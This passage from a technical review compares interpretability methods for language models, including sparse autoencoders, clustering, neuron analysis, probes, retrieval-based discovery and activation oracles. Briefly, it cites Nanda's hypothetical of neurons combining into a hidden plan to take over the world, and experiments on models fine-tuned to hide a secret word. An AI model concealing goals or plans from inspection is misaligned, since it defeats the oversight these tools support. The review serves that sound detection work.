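ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a table of weights, and b and c are fixed offsets. The result fᵢ is the strength of latent i. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the atoms dᵢ. There is one atom for each latent, and every atom has length 1:

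x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and atoms to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over all the activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds a cost for latent activity, at a price λ that the researcher sets. If the atoms could have any length, training could avoid the penalty by making the atoms longer and the latents weaker.

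A dictionary usually has many more atoms than the activation vector has numbers, so the same vector has many possible descriptions, and the penalty is used to choose between them. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.6, 0.8) can be described as 0.6 of the first atom plus 0.8 of the second, with a penalty of 1.4λ. It can also be described as the third atom alone, which is favoured because its penalty is only λ.

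The penalty also makes the latents too weak. Suppose one atom at strength 1 would rebuild a vector perfectly. At strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k strongest latents for each vector and setting the rest to zero.

The encoder is deliberately simple, partly because finding the sparsest description of a vector is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful algorithm might find concepts in the activity that the model itself cannot access.

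They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Some latents stopped activating during training, so they periodically reset these to match vectors that the dictionary reconstructed poorly, much as *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* revives unused codebook entries.

Cunningham and colleagues had independently applied sparse autoencoders to language models slightly earlier in 2023. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. According to a summary in the LessWrong discussion *i am the golden gate bridge*, they identified millions of concepts, with latents that respond across languages and to both text and images.

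### Clustering as the case with one active atom

Clustering is what remains of a sparse dictionary when only one atom can be active at a time. Leave out the offset b and suppose that a single atom d at strength f has to rebuild x. The best strength is x·d, as long as that is positive, and the remaining squared error is

‖x‖² (1 − cos²(d, x))

The best atom is therefore the one with the highest cosine similarity to x, which is also the one that spherical k-means would choose. The two methods still differ slightly in how they fit the atoms, because the squared error gives long vectors more weight. If the strength must also be exactly 1 and the atoms can have any length, the error becomes ‖x − d‖², and the method is ordinary k-means. (A trained encoder only approximates these choices, so it may not pick the nearest atom.)

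Allowing several atoms at once makes a large difference when concepts combine freely. For example, one direction stands for food and another for the first word of a sentence.

| Token | Activation vector | Group | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cheese" in mid-sentence | (1, 0) | 1 | Food |
| "The" at the start | (0, 1) | 2 | First word |
| "Cheese" at the start | (1, 1) | 3 | Food, first word |

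Clustering needs three groups to keep these tokens apart, but a dictionary needs only two atoms. In general, n independent on-off concepts can form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations with at least one concept present, and each combination is a possible group. Ten concepts give 1,023 possible groups but need only ten atoms. Eleven concepts give 2,047 possible groups, more than the 2,000 atoms that Wu and colleagues used for *Emma*.

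These numbers of groups are maximums. If no more than two of the ten concepts ever occur together, only 55 combinations are possible. If the concepts exclude one another, as the days of the week mostly do, ten concepts need only ten groups and clustering loses nothing.

The dictionary's advantage also depends on the network combining concepts by adding their directions. If the network represented "Cheese" at the start of a sentence by a direction unrelated to the other two, the dictionary would need a third atom as well.

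### Broad and narrow concepts

A larger dictionary often uses several latents for a concept that a smaller one represents with a single latent, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, this latent split into separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text.

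Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the loss would produce the split even if the network had a general representation of base64, so the split doesn't show that the network lacks one.

Suppose the network does have a direction p for base64, and adds a direction a for digits or b for letters. All three directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A person would probably choose p, a and b as the atoms, so a base64 digit would need two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. But a dictionary with one atom along p + a and another along p + b can rebuild the same vectors with a single latent at strength √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty on total strength is lower, so training favours the dictionary without an atom for base64 in general.

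A related failure, absorption, can occur when the broad concept sometimes appears by itself. Take a dictionary with one atom for tennis and another for tennis rackets, again at right angles. A picture of a racket activates both at strength 1. Now tilt the racket atom slightly towards the tennis atom, so that it points along "racket plus ε times tennis". The racket latent now supplies some of the tennis, so the tennis latent can be weaker. The total strength is

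√(1 + ε²) + 1 − ε

This is 2 when ε is 0, about 1.90 when ε is 0.1, and 1.41 when ε is 1. Even a tiny tilt reduces the loss, and the tilt grows until the tennis latent is inactive whenever a racket is present. Anyone using that latent to find pictures of tennis would miss the ones with rackets. TopK has no penalty on strength, but absorption still frees one of the k places for another latent.

Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only when another is on. But a narrow concept in a hierarchy appears only when a broader one does, as a tennis racket appears only with tennis. Independent concepts that are each often absent don't have this problem, so the loss suits the counting example above much better than it suits a hierarchy.

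The proof concerns an ideal dictionary whose latent strengths don't have to come from a simple encoder, so Dorrell also tested real autoencoders. They satisfied the conditions on their training data but violated them increasingly often on data less like it. A latent's behaviour therefore depends partly on the mix of text the researcher chose for training.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measured absorption in autoencoders trained on visual data, including some designed to produce hierarchies. One score is the probability that the broad latent is active when the narrow one is, which should be close to 1. Another measures whether the broad latent gets stronger as its narrow ones do. This score can detect a softer form of absorption, in which a strong racket latent weakens the tennis latent without turning it off.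 They found that the latents were a reasonable starting point for hierarchies, but that both forms of absorption systematically damaged those hierarchies.

Agglomerative clustering, by contrast, always keeps the broad concept, because every member of a small group in its tree also belongs to the larger group above it. But each token has only one branch in the tree, so a tree that places "Cheese" with foods can't also place it with other first words.

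### Very wide dictionaries turn back into groups

The L1 penalty discourages even a large dictionary from including both broad and narrow concepts. Every atom has length 1, so the total strength of the latents is at least the length of the vector they add up to, and equals it only when all the active atoms point the same way. The penalty for representing any vector is therefore lowest when a single atom points straight at it, and the dictionary reuses atoms across different vectors only because it has too few to give each vector its own.

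In the example with ten concepts, suppose the ten directions are at right angles and every concept is present at strength 1. Ten separate latents would have a total strength of 10, while a single latent for the whole combination would have a strength of √10, or about 3.2. A dictionary with room for 1,023 atoms would therefore do best to give each combination its own atom, which would recreate the list of groups the dictionary was meant to avoid.

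Dorrell shows that this happens in the limit. As the dictionary widens, its categories become finer until each distinct direction in the data has its own atom. Real dictionaries are much too small to reach that point, but common combinations are likely to receive atoms first, since that saves the most. The dictionary's size therefore influences which concepts a researcher finds, just as the number of groups does in clustering.

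### Concepts that form curves

The equations treat each concept as a fixed direction that can be stronger or weaker. Some concepts, such as temperature or the day of the week, have a range of values instead. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues wrote sentences that differed mainly in one such value and plotted the activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors lay along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, and those for the days of the week formed a ring. When the researchers gradually moved the activity from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the curve.

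A dictionary can represent a ring in two ways. It can use a few atoms that span the plane containing the ring, with latent strengths that vary smoothly from one day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Or it can give each part of the ring its own atoms, which they call tiling.

The penalty favours tiling when there are enough atoms. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four atoms pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every day, with a total latent strength that averages about 1.27. With seven atoms, one for each day, the total is only 1. The day atoms are easy to name, but a list of them doesn't show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday.

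Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors of 128 numbers, made by adding points from known curves and surfaces. A dictionary of 512 atoms captured these shapes best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer active, unrelated shapes shared the same atoms. With many more, several redundant atoms responded to each point and individual atoms became less specific, which the researchers call dilution. They found a similar mixture of capture and tiling in autoencoders trained on real language models.

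Bhalla and colleagues then looked for groups of latents that fire together more or less often than expected. On the artificial data, these groups matched the original shapes. In language models, the search found both known and new curves. They still consider this method unreliable because some latents respond to a mixture of things, but they think it is the best option with current autoencoders.

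Anthropic's researchers had argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread that most interpretability work could adapt easily to concepts with several dimensions, as long as representations remained linear. The model that Bhalla and colleagues use still treats each activation vector as a sum, in this case of points from several curves, but it drops the assumption that one latent corresponds to one concept. If the model is right, the concept is the whole ring, and the latents are pieces of it that can differ between training runs.

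### A comparison between a codebook and a dictionary

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* directly compares the two approaches. The researchers again removed a unit's direction and measured the change in the model's confidence, this time using a ready-made autoencoder for Qwen3.5-2B.

| Task | Change with codebook group | Change with strongest latent | Codebook groups | Latents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
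| News topics (AG News) | 0.444 | 0.338 | 399 | 1,834 |
| Film reviews (ERASER) | 0.296 | 0.058 | 398 | 601 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 0.304 | 0.093 | 398 | 918 |

The codebook produced the larger change on all three tasks, by a factor of about five on the film reviews. But the procedure first turned the autoencoder into a clustering method by assigning each token to its strongest latent, discarding the other latents, and averaging the activation vectors of all tokens that shared a latent. It then removed the direction of this average, not the latent's atom.

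An autoencoder is designed to describe each activation with several latents. If a film review activates one latent for negative opinions, another for films and a third for the end of a text, the strongest of these may have little to do with the model's verdict on the review. A codebook entry must represent the whole vector, so it will include the negative opinion along with everything else. Comparing one group with one latent is therefore uneven, because the latent gives only part of the autoencoder's description.

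The training data also favoured the codebook, which learned from examples of the same task, while the autoencoder was pretrained. A larger change in confidence doesn't necessarily mean a better concept. Removing a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the activation vector removes 81% of the vector's squared length. So removing a group average that closely resembles the vector could disrupt the model's decision without isolating a particular concept.

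The researchers describe the comparison as complementary and don't treat the autoencoder as a baseline. Their result suggests that a codebook is better for giving each decision a single label. A fairer test of the dictionary would remove several active latents at once and have each method remove the same amount of the vector.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

A transformer's MLP layers already have the form of a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the vector that the layer passes on. The layer's total contribution is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, like the output of an autoencoder's decoder. In LLaMA-3-8B, each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons but passes on a vector of only 4,096 numbers, so this built-in dictionary has 3.5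 times as many atoms as dimensions.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder latents on a grammatical task. Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", or handle harder cases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. They then measured

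faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. The subscripts stand for the reduced model (C), the full model (M) and a model with every unit set to its average (∅). A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons are enough to reproduce the full preference.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and setting them to their average values removed nearly all of the preference, which was about as good as the result with latents. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are added together. Using the neurons' own activations made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating influence removed the remaining difference between neurons and latents.

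An explanation built from neurons also avoids the error term that learned dictionaries introduce. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activity perfectly, and nobody can interpret the part its latents miss. But the grammatical task is narrow, and a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each neuron also does several other things.

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of MLP neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss on general text rose by only 2.9%. Neurons therefore have most of their effect when they are strongly active. The remaining activity is still less sparse than a typical dictionary's. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, switching off the same share would leave about 1,100 active for each token, whereas TopK autoencoders often allow fewer than 100 active latents.

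Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other parts of the network were involved. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated meanings.

Cammarata argues that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings are connected. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V-shaped outline, since it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Another neuron, in a language model, responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". In this view, a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones during training.

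A learned dictionary might still give cat faces and car fronts separate atoms. Both descriptions could be accurate, since one describes what the neuron detects and the other what people see in the images. The 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B includes neurons that have small related functions alongside one main one. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against treating that estimate as a directly comparable improvement on the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL, a much older model.

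Shone and Dunlap, who judge neurons by what they add to the output, also found that a neuron's fixed vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They read these meanings with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a change in one layer's activity affects the model's final output, averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens add enough noise to corrupt this average. They got better readings by clustering the activations first and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Shone and Dunlap's figures may therefore change somewhat as the tool improves.

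### What this means for superposition

Rotated concept directions, described earlier, are one way a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give another. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and each input contains one of four equally common concepts, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model can predict the token after A perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues saw the same result when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active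 at a time.

Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata found that 99 to 100% of them were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

This weakens one of the main reasons for learning a dictionary, but it doesn't show that superposition is absent. Each of the 14,336 neurons in a LLaMA-3-8B layer adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the same 4,096-dimensional vector, and so do the neurons in the other 31 layers. These fixed vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. If most of the neurons stand for different concepts, the vector passed between layers must represent more concepts than it has dimensions, even if every neuron has exactly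 one meaning.

Most of the clustering methods described earlier also work on that vector. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to it too, which a list of MLP neurons doesn't cover. So far, the evidence that neurons are clean gives researchers a good reason to try them before training a dictionary on an MLP layer. It is less clear that neurons can replace a dictionary for the vector between layers.

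Even a complete list of neurons might miss concepts that exist only in combinations. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives a deliberately odd example in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, so accurate descriptions of both neurons would not reveal the plan.

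## How do units found without labels compare with probes trained on labels?

A dictionary, a set of clusters or a list of neurons gives a researcher thousands of units, and the researcher must then work out which, if any, matches the concept of interest. To train a probe, the researcher chooses the concept first and uses labelled examples to find a direction for it.

### Getting a direction from labels

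A linear probe gives every neuron a weight. With the weights written as a vector w, the probe's estimate of the probability that an activation vector h contains the concept is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where b is a fixed offset and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average penalty over the labelled examples. The penalty is −ln p if the concept is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent, so a confident mistake costs far more than a marginal one.

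A simpler method, difference in means, needs no training:

w = (mean of the vectors with the concept) − (mean of the vectors without it)

The score is again w·h. For food words in the toy table from the first section, w = (0.83, −0.33, 0.67, −0.88). "Cheese" and "cake" score 1.13 and 1.18, and the other three tokens score below −0.4.

A trained probe and a difference in means can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus some noise, and a second neuron carries only the same noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron cancels the noise. The difference in means is roughly (1, 0), which is the direction in which the network represents the concept. A trained probe's direction may therefore be a poor guide to how the network represents a concept, even when the probe reads it well.

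A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. An activation vector contains traces of much of the input, and training the probe favours any trace that correlates with the label. That trace may not represent the intended concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. A linear probe trained to separate the two responded most strongly to punctuation, so a high score on that dataset is not evidence that the model can recognise machine-written text.

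### Population averaging

Wu and colleagues have their own method that uses labels, called population averaging. It produces chunks as defined earlier, each a ball around a mean, over a subset of neurons. They find the chunk for "cheese" as follows.

1. Run the model on a passage and average the activation vectors at the last token of each "cheese".
2. Keep only the neurons that stay within a set tolerance of their average at every occurrence.
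3. Over those neurons, measure how far each occurrence lies from the mean. The largest of these distances becomes the radius.
4. Repeat this for 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and keep the one that best separates "cheese" from other tokens in the passage.

In the toy table, population averaging with a tolerance of 0.2 keeps neurons 1 and 3 for the food words "cheese" and "cake". It drops neuron 4 because the two words differ too much on it, but difference in means gave that neuron its largest weight.

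The radius always reaches the farthest occurrence, so the ball contains every "cheese" in the training passage at any tolerance. The choice of tolerance therefore depends only on how many other tokens the ball includes by mistake. The method selects neurons that are steady for the concept, even if they behave the same way elsewhere, so a neuron that is always at 0.5 would pass. A single unusual occurrence is enough to exclude a neuron, which is a problem for words that appear in many contexts. The method generally worked better for words with specific meanings than for prepositions, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has many different chunks for a preposition, which averaging blurs together.

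One experiment compared population averaging with a ready-made sparse autoencoder for LLaMA-3 on the words "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". The autoencoder's detectors were the latents most active on each word, with activation thresholds chosen from the training passage. Population averaging detected the words better overall, with many true positives and few false positives in every layer.

The test was small, with one paragraph for training and one for testing. Both were about cheesecake and described cheese and cake as a match made in heaven. The comparison was also uneven, because population averaging can draw on up to 4,096 neurons and uses the labels to fit a mean for each, while a single latent gets only a threshold. The most active latent also may not be the most specific one, since a latent for food in general might fire strongly on all three words. Wu and colleagues later applied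 population averaging to the 100 most common English words and to three other models, again with one passage for training and one for testing.

An ordinary probe would have been a more informative comparison, because it uses the same labels. Detecting the current word is also fairly easy. Every token has a fixed vector at the input layer, and Wu and colleagues note that detection is usually perfect there.

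### AxBench

*AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison. (Shuchen Wu, who led the chunking work, is a different person.) The comparison used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. Each method could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept and was tested on about 72. Some test examples were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense.

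The detection test used AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering test added a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it wrote. Another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The three ratings were combined so that a low rating on any one pulls down the overall score.

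| Method | Use of labels | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | To compute the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | To train the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | To pick the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | To train a classifier | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |

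The concepts came from descriptions that a language model had written for the autoencoders' latents, so each concept should have had a matching latent. But the latent with that description detected the concept poorly. Choosing the latent that performed best on the labelled examples closed 90% of the gap to difference in means. This suggests that the poor detection came mostly from the descriptions rather than the latents.

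That inference needs some caution, because the best of thousands of latents may do well by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders with core parts left at random values did about as well as fully trained ones when the best single latent was used to detect a concept. Another reason for caution is that word counting, which ignores the model's activity, reaches 0.914, so many of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone.

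The steering results fit the two-neuron example above. The trained probe detected concepts as well as difference in means did, but steered less than half as well. Choosing latents by their detection score didn't improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and named the latents after those tags. On several forums, the matched latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench. Prompting still did better. They kept only the 50 strongest matches per forum, so the result applies only to the best-matched latents. Prompting also improved with their tags, so the simpler names probably made the task easier for every method. Still, the latents were found without labels, and adding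 good labels afterwards made them much more useful.

### Probing with 113 datasets

A sparse autoencoder computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain any information that the vector lacks. They could still help a probe by making the information easier to use. If one latent already represents the concept, a few labeled examples should be enough to find it, whereas an ordinary probe has to learn thousands of weights.

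Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared this approach with five ordinary methods, including a linear probe, applied directly to the activation vectors.

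One study tested whether adding probes built on latents, the units found without labels, improves on the ordinary methods alone. For each task, the researchers selected the method that did best on a validation set and measured its AUROC on fresh test data. They did this once with the latent-based probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a latent-based probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

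On average, the latents gave no meaningful advantage when labels were scarce, imbalanced or wrong, even though they should have helped most in such conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half the labels. The latents also often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

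An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found that latent-based probes had a slight advantage over ordinary probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such an advantage. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, the latent-based probe did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the latent-based probe could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probe was still limited to the last token. When the ordinary probe could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

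One result looks better for latents, though only on mislabelled sentences. A standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contains many wrong labels, about 25% by the majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text was right much more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels. This could be a benefit of using units that nobody fitted to the labels. However, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that were originally labelled correctly. Part of its apparent advantage is that it agrees with the original labels less often, whether or not they are correct.

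Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using test prompts unlike the training ones. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Newer dictionaries haven't clearly done better than older ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used the same 113 tasks to test a dictionary learned by a different method, sparse coding. With one or five latents, the dictionary scored close to the strongest autoencoders.

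### Known and unknown concepts

All of these tests, whether of detection or steering, start with a concept that somebody has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders are valuable for discovering concepts that nobody has named in advance, which these tests don't measure. For example, a researcher who wants to find out which concepts predict that people will click on a headline can't train probes for them, because the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts to label.

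A concept counts as "unknown" here if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it is the one that matters, even if it is as familiar as surprise. Peng and colleagues also point to some encouraging results from using autoencoders on known concepts.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used latents to discover differences between models' answers. They passed the answers through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of about 61,500 described latents fired in each one, and compared how often each latent fired for each model. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. Having a language model read the answers and propose differences cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it proposed were smaller on average.

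In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Pairs of latents that fired together revealed the combinations. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. Two of the DeepMind researchers behind the negative results, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote this paper.

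The argument of Peng and colleagues is sound, because losing to a probe doesn't settle how useful a method is when no probe is possible. But it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are the best way to find unknown concepts, which would require comparing them with other methods that don't need the concept in advance. Jiang and colleagues also used latents to study texts, many written by other models, so their results don't show that the latents are the units Llama itself uses.

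### Discovery by retrieval

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) makes such a comparison. Its method, HARP, involves no training. It starts with a database of 26 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 9B, each stored with the text around its token. A language model agent receives an unfamiliar activation vector a, without the text that produced it, and works through a loop.

1. Retrieve the stored vectors most similar to a, and read the text that goes with them.
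2. Look for a common theme, such as music.
3. Average the vectors that fit the theme, or subtract the average of some that don't, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
4. Remove that direction from the original vector: a′ = a − (a·u)u.
5. Search again with a′. If the theme has gone from the results, accept the concept and look for the next one.

HARP also corrects for the direction that all activations share by subtracting the average activation from every vector and ignoring the ten directions of greatest variation when it searches.

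Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activation vectors over each passage and extracted five main concepts from the average. A language model then compared these concepts with reference concepts written by people, and separately with the passage itself. HARP beat a ready-made sparse autoencoder on both datasets in both comparisons. They reported that HARP's five concepts together captured 1.9 times as much of a passage's content as the autoencoder's.

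This seriously challenges the claim that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovery, but the comparison has weaknesses. HARP did badly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal texts, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some. They rightly regard this flexibility as an advantage of the method, but the autoencoder got no such help. The autoencoder's answers also depended on short, often vague descriptions of its latents, whereas HARP's agent read the retrieved text directly. In addition, the autoencoder was trained on single tokens but was given averages over whole passages. A concept that appears strongly in one token out of a hundred may be too diluted in the average for its latent to fire.

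The test also differs from the uses Peng and colleagues propose. Some of their best evidence comes from autoencoders trained on the dataset under study, not ready-made ones. They typically ask about thousands of texts at once, and running an agent many times would be expensive, while latents can be computed once and reused. The reference concepts also describe what a passage is about, which may not be how the model represents it.

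HARP undermines the idea that discovery needs a trained dictionary. It searches for the target vector without labels, and its directions are averages of similar activity, much like the centre of a cluster. The difference is that HARP builds each direction on request.

HARP can also build a direction for a known concept. Its agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept and takes the difference in means, so a language model in effect supplies the labels. On ten AxBench concepts, these directions had an average AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.704 for the latents whose descriptions defined the concepts.

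### Asking a model what an activation means

Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced in December 2025, are a third option. An oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activation vectors. Researchers insert a vector into the oracle's own activity at a placeholder in the prompt, ask something like "What is the secret word?", and get an answer in words. Training uses many labelled examples of vectors, questions and answers, but a user can then ask about a concept that had no labels of its own.

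Balasubramanian and Feizi also compared HARP with an oracle. One task was to recover secret words from 20 versions of Gemma fine-tuned to hint at a word without saying it. The oracle found the word, or a closely related one, 80% of the time, compared with 73% for HARP and 51% for the sparse autoencoder, although the paper's abstract lists this task among HARP's wins. HARP needed only one search of its database per guess, so looking up similar activations can do much of what the oracle does on this task.

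The oracle did less well on the ten AxBench concepts. Its AUROC was 0.877, but this fell to 0.756 when the texts without the concept were on closely related topics, while HARP's fell only from 0.892 to 0.856. The oracle may rely partly on surface cues, although each concept had only two to eight of these harder texts. When asked for five concepts, the oracle often named the same one twice in different words.

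An oracle's answer in words is convenient but hard to check. Unlike a probe or a latent, it doesn't come with a direction that a researcher can test on new text or use for steering. A plausible answer may also partly reflect the oracle's general knowledge of which things tend to occur together.

### A probe trained without labels

Sometimes a researcher knows which concept to look for but has no reliable labels. An important example is whether a model represents a statement as true, particularly when people can't tell whether it is. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe for truth using logical consistency instead of labels.

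For each question, they write one version with the answer "yes", x⁺, and one with the answer "no", x⁻. Exactly one of the two should be true. They record the activation vector for each version and subtract the average over all the "yes" versions or all the "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which answer it is looking at. Then they train a probe p to minimise the average of

L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

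The first term of the loss is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize this term by always answering 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Across six models and ten datasets, the resulting probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

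The loss has no term for truth itself. A perfect probe and its exact opposite both have a loss of zero, so something else has to settle which side means "true". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further. Take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has more than ten words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

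p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. The probe's answer to every question is h, which is unrelated to truth.

The proof allows any function as a probe, but a linear probe can behave this way only if the activation vectors contain a suitable direction. The proof alone therefore doesn't show what training will find in practice. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used questions about whether film reviews were positive and added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", at random to the end of each prompt. The trained probes often separated the "banana" prompts from the "shed" prompts instead of separating right answers from wrong ones. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to pick up her opinion.

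## Do good scores and plausible names show that a unit is real?

A cluster, chunk or latent may not mean what its name suggests, as with the truth probe that actually detected "banana".

Calling a unit "food words" can mean two things. It can mean that the name fits because the unit is active on food words and little else. It can also mean that the network learned a distinct pattern for food words during training and the search found it. The name can fit perfectly even if the unit is a by-product of the search method.

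### How a unit gets its name

The simplest way to name a unit is to read the inputs that activate it most strongly and write down what they have in common. This can make the name too narrow. If a unit for food responds most strongly to cheese, its top ten examples may all mention cheese. Reading examples for thousands of units is also slow.

A quicker way to name units is to correlate them with an existing set of tags, as Wu and colleagues did with parts of speech. But this method can only assign names from that set, so a unit that matches none of the tags still gets the closest one.

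In automated interpretation, a language model is given examples that activate a unit and writes a short description of the unit. Another model is given the description, but not the activations, and predicts where the unit will be active in other text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes three common tests of these predictions.

| Test | Task for the scoring model | Basis of the score |
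|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the unit's activation at every token | Correlation with the real activations |
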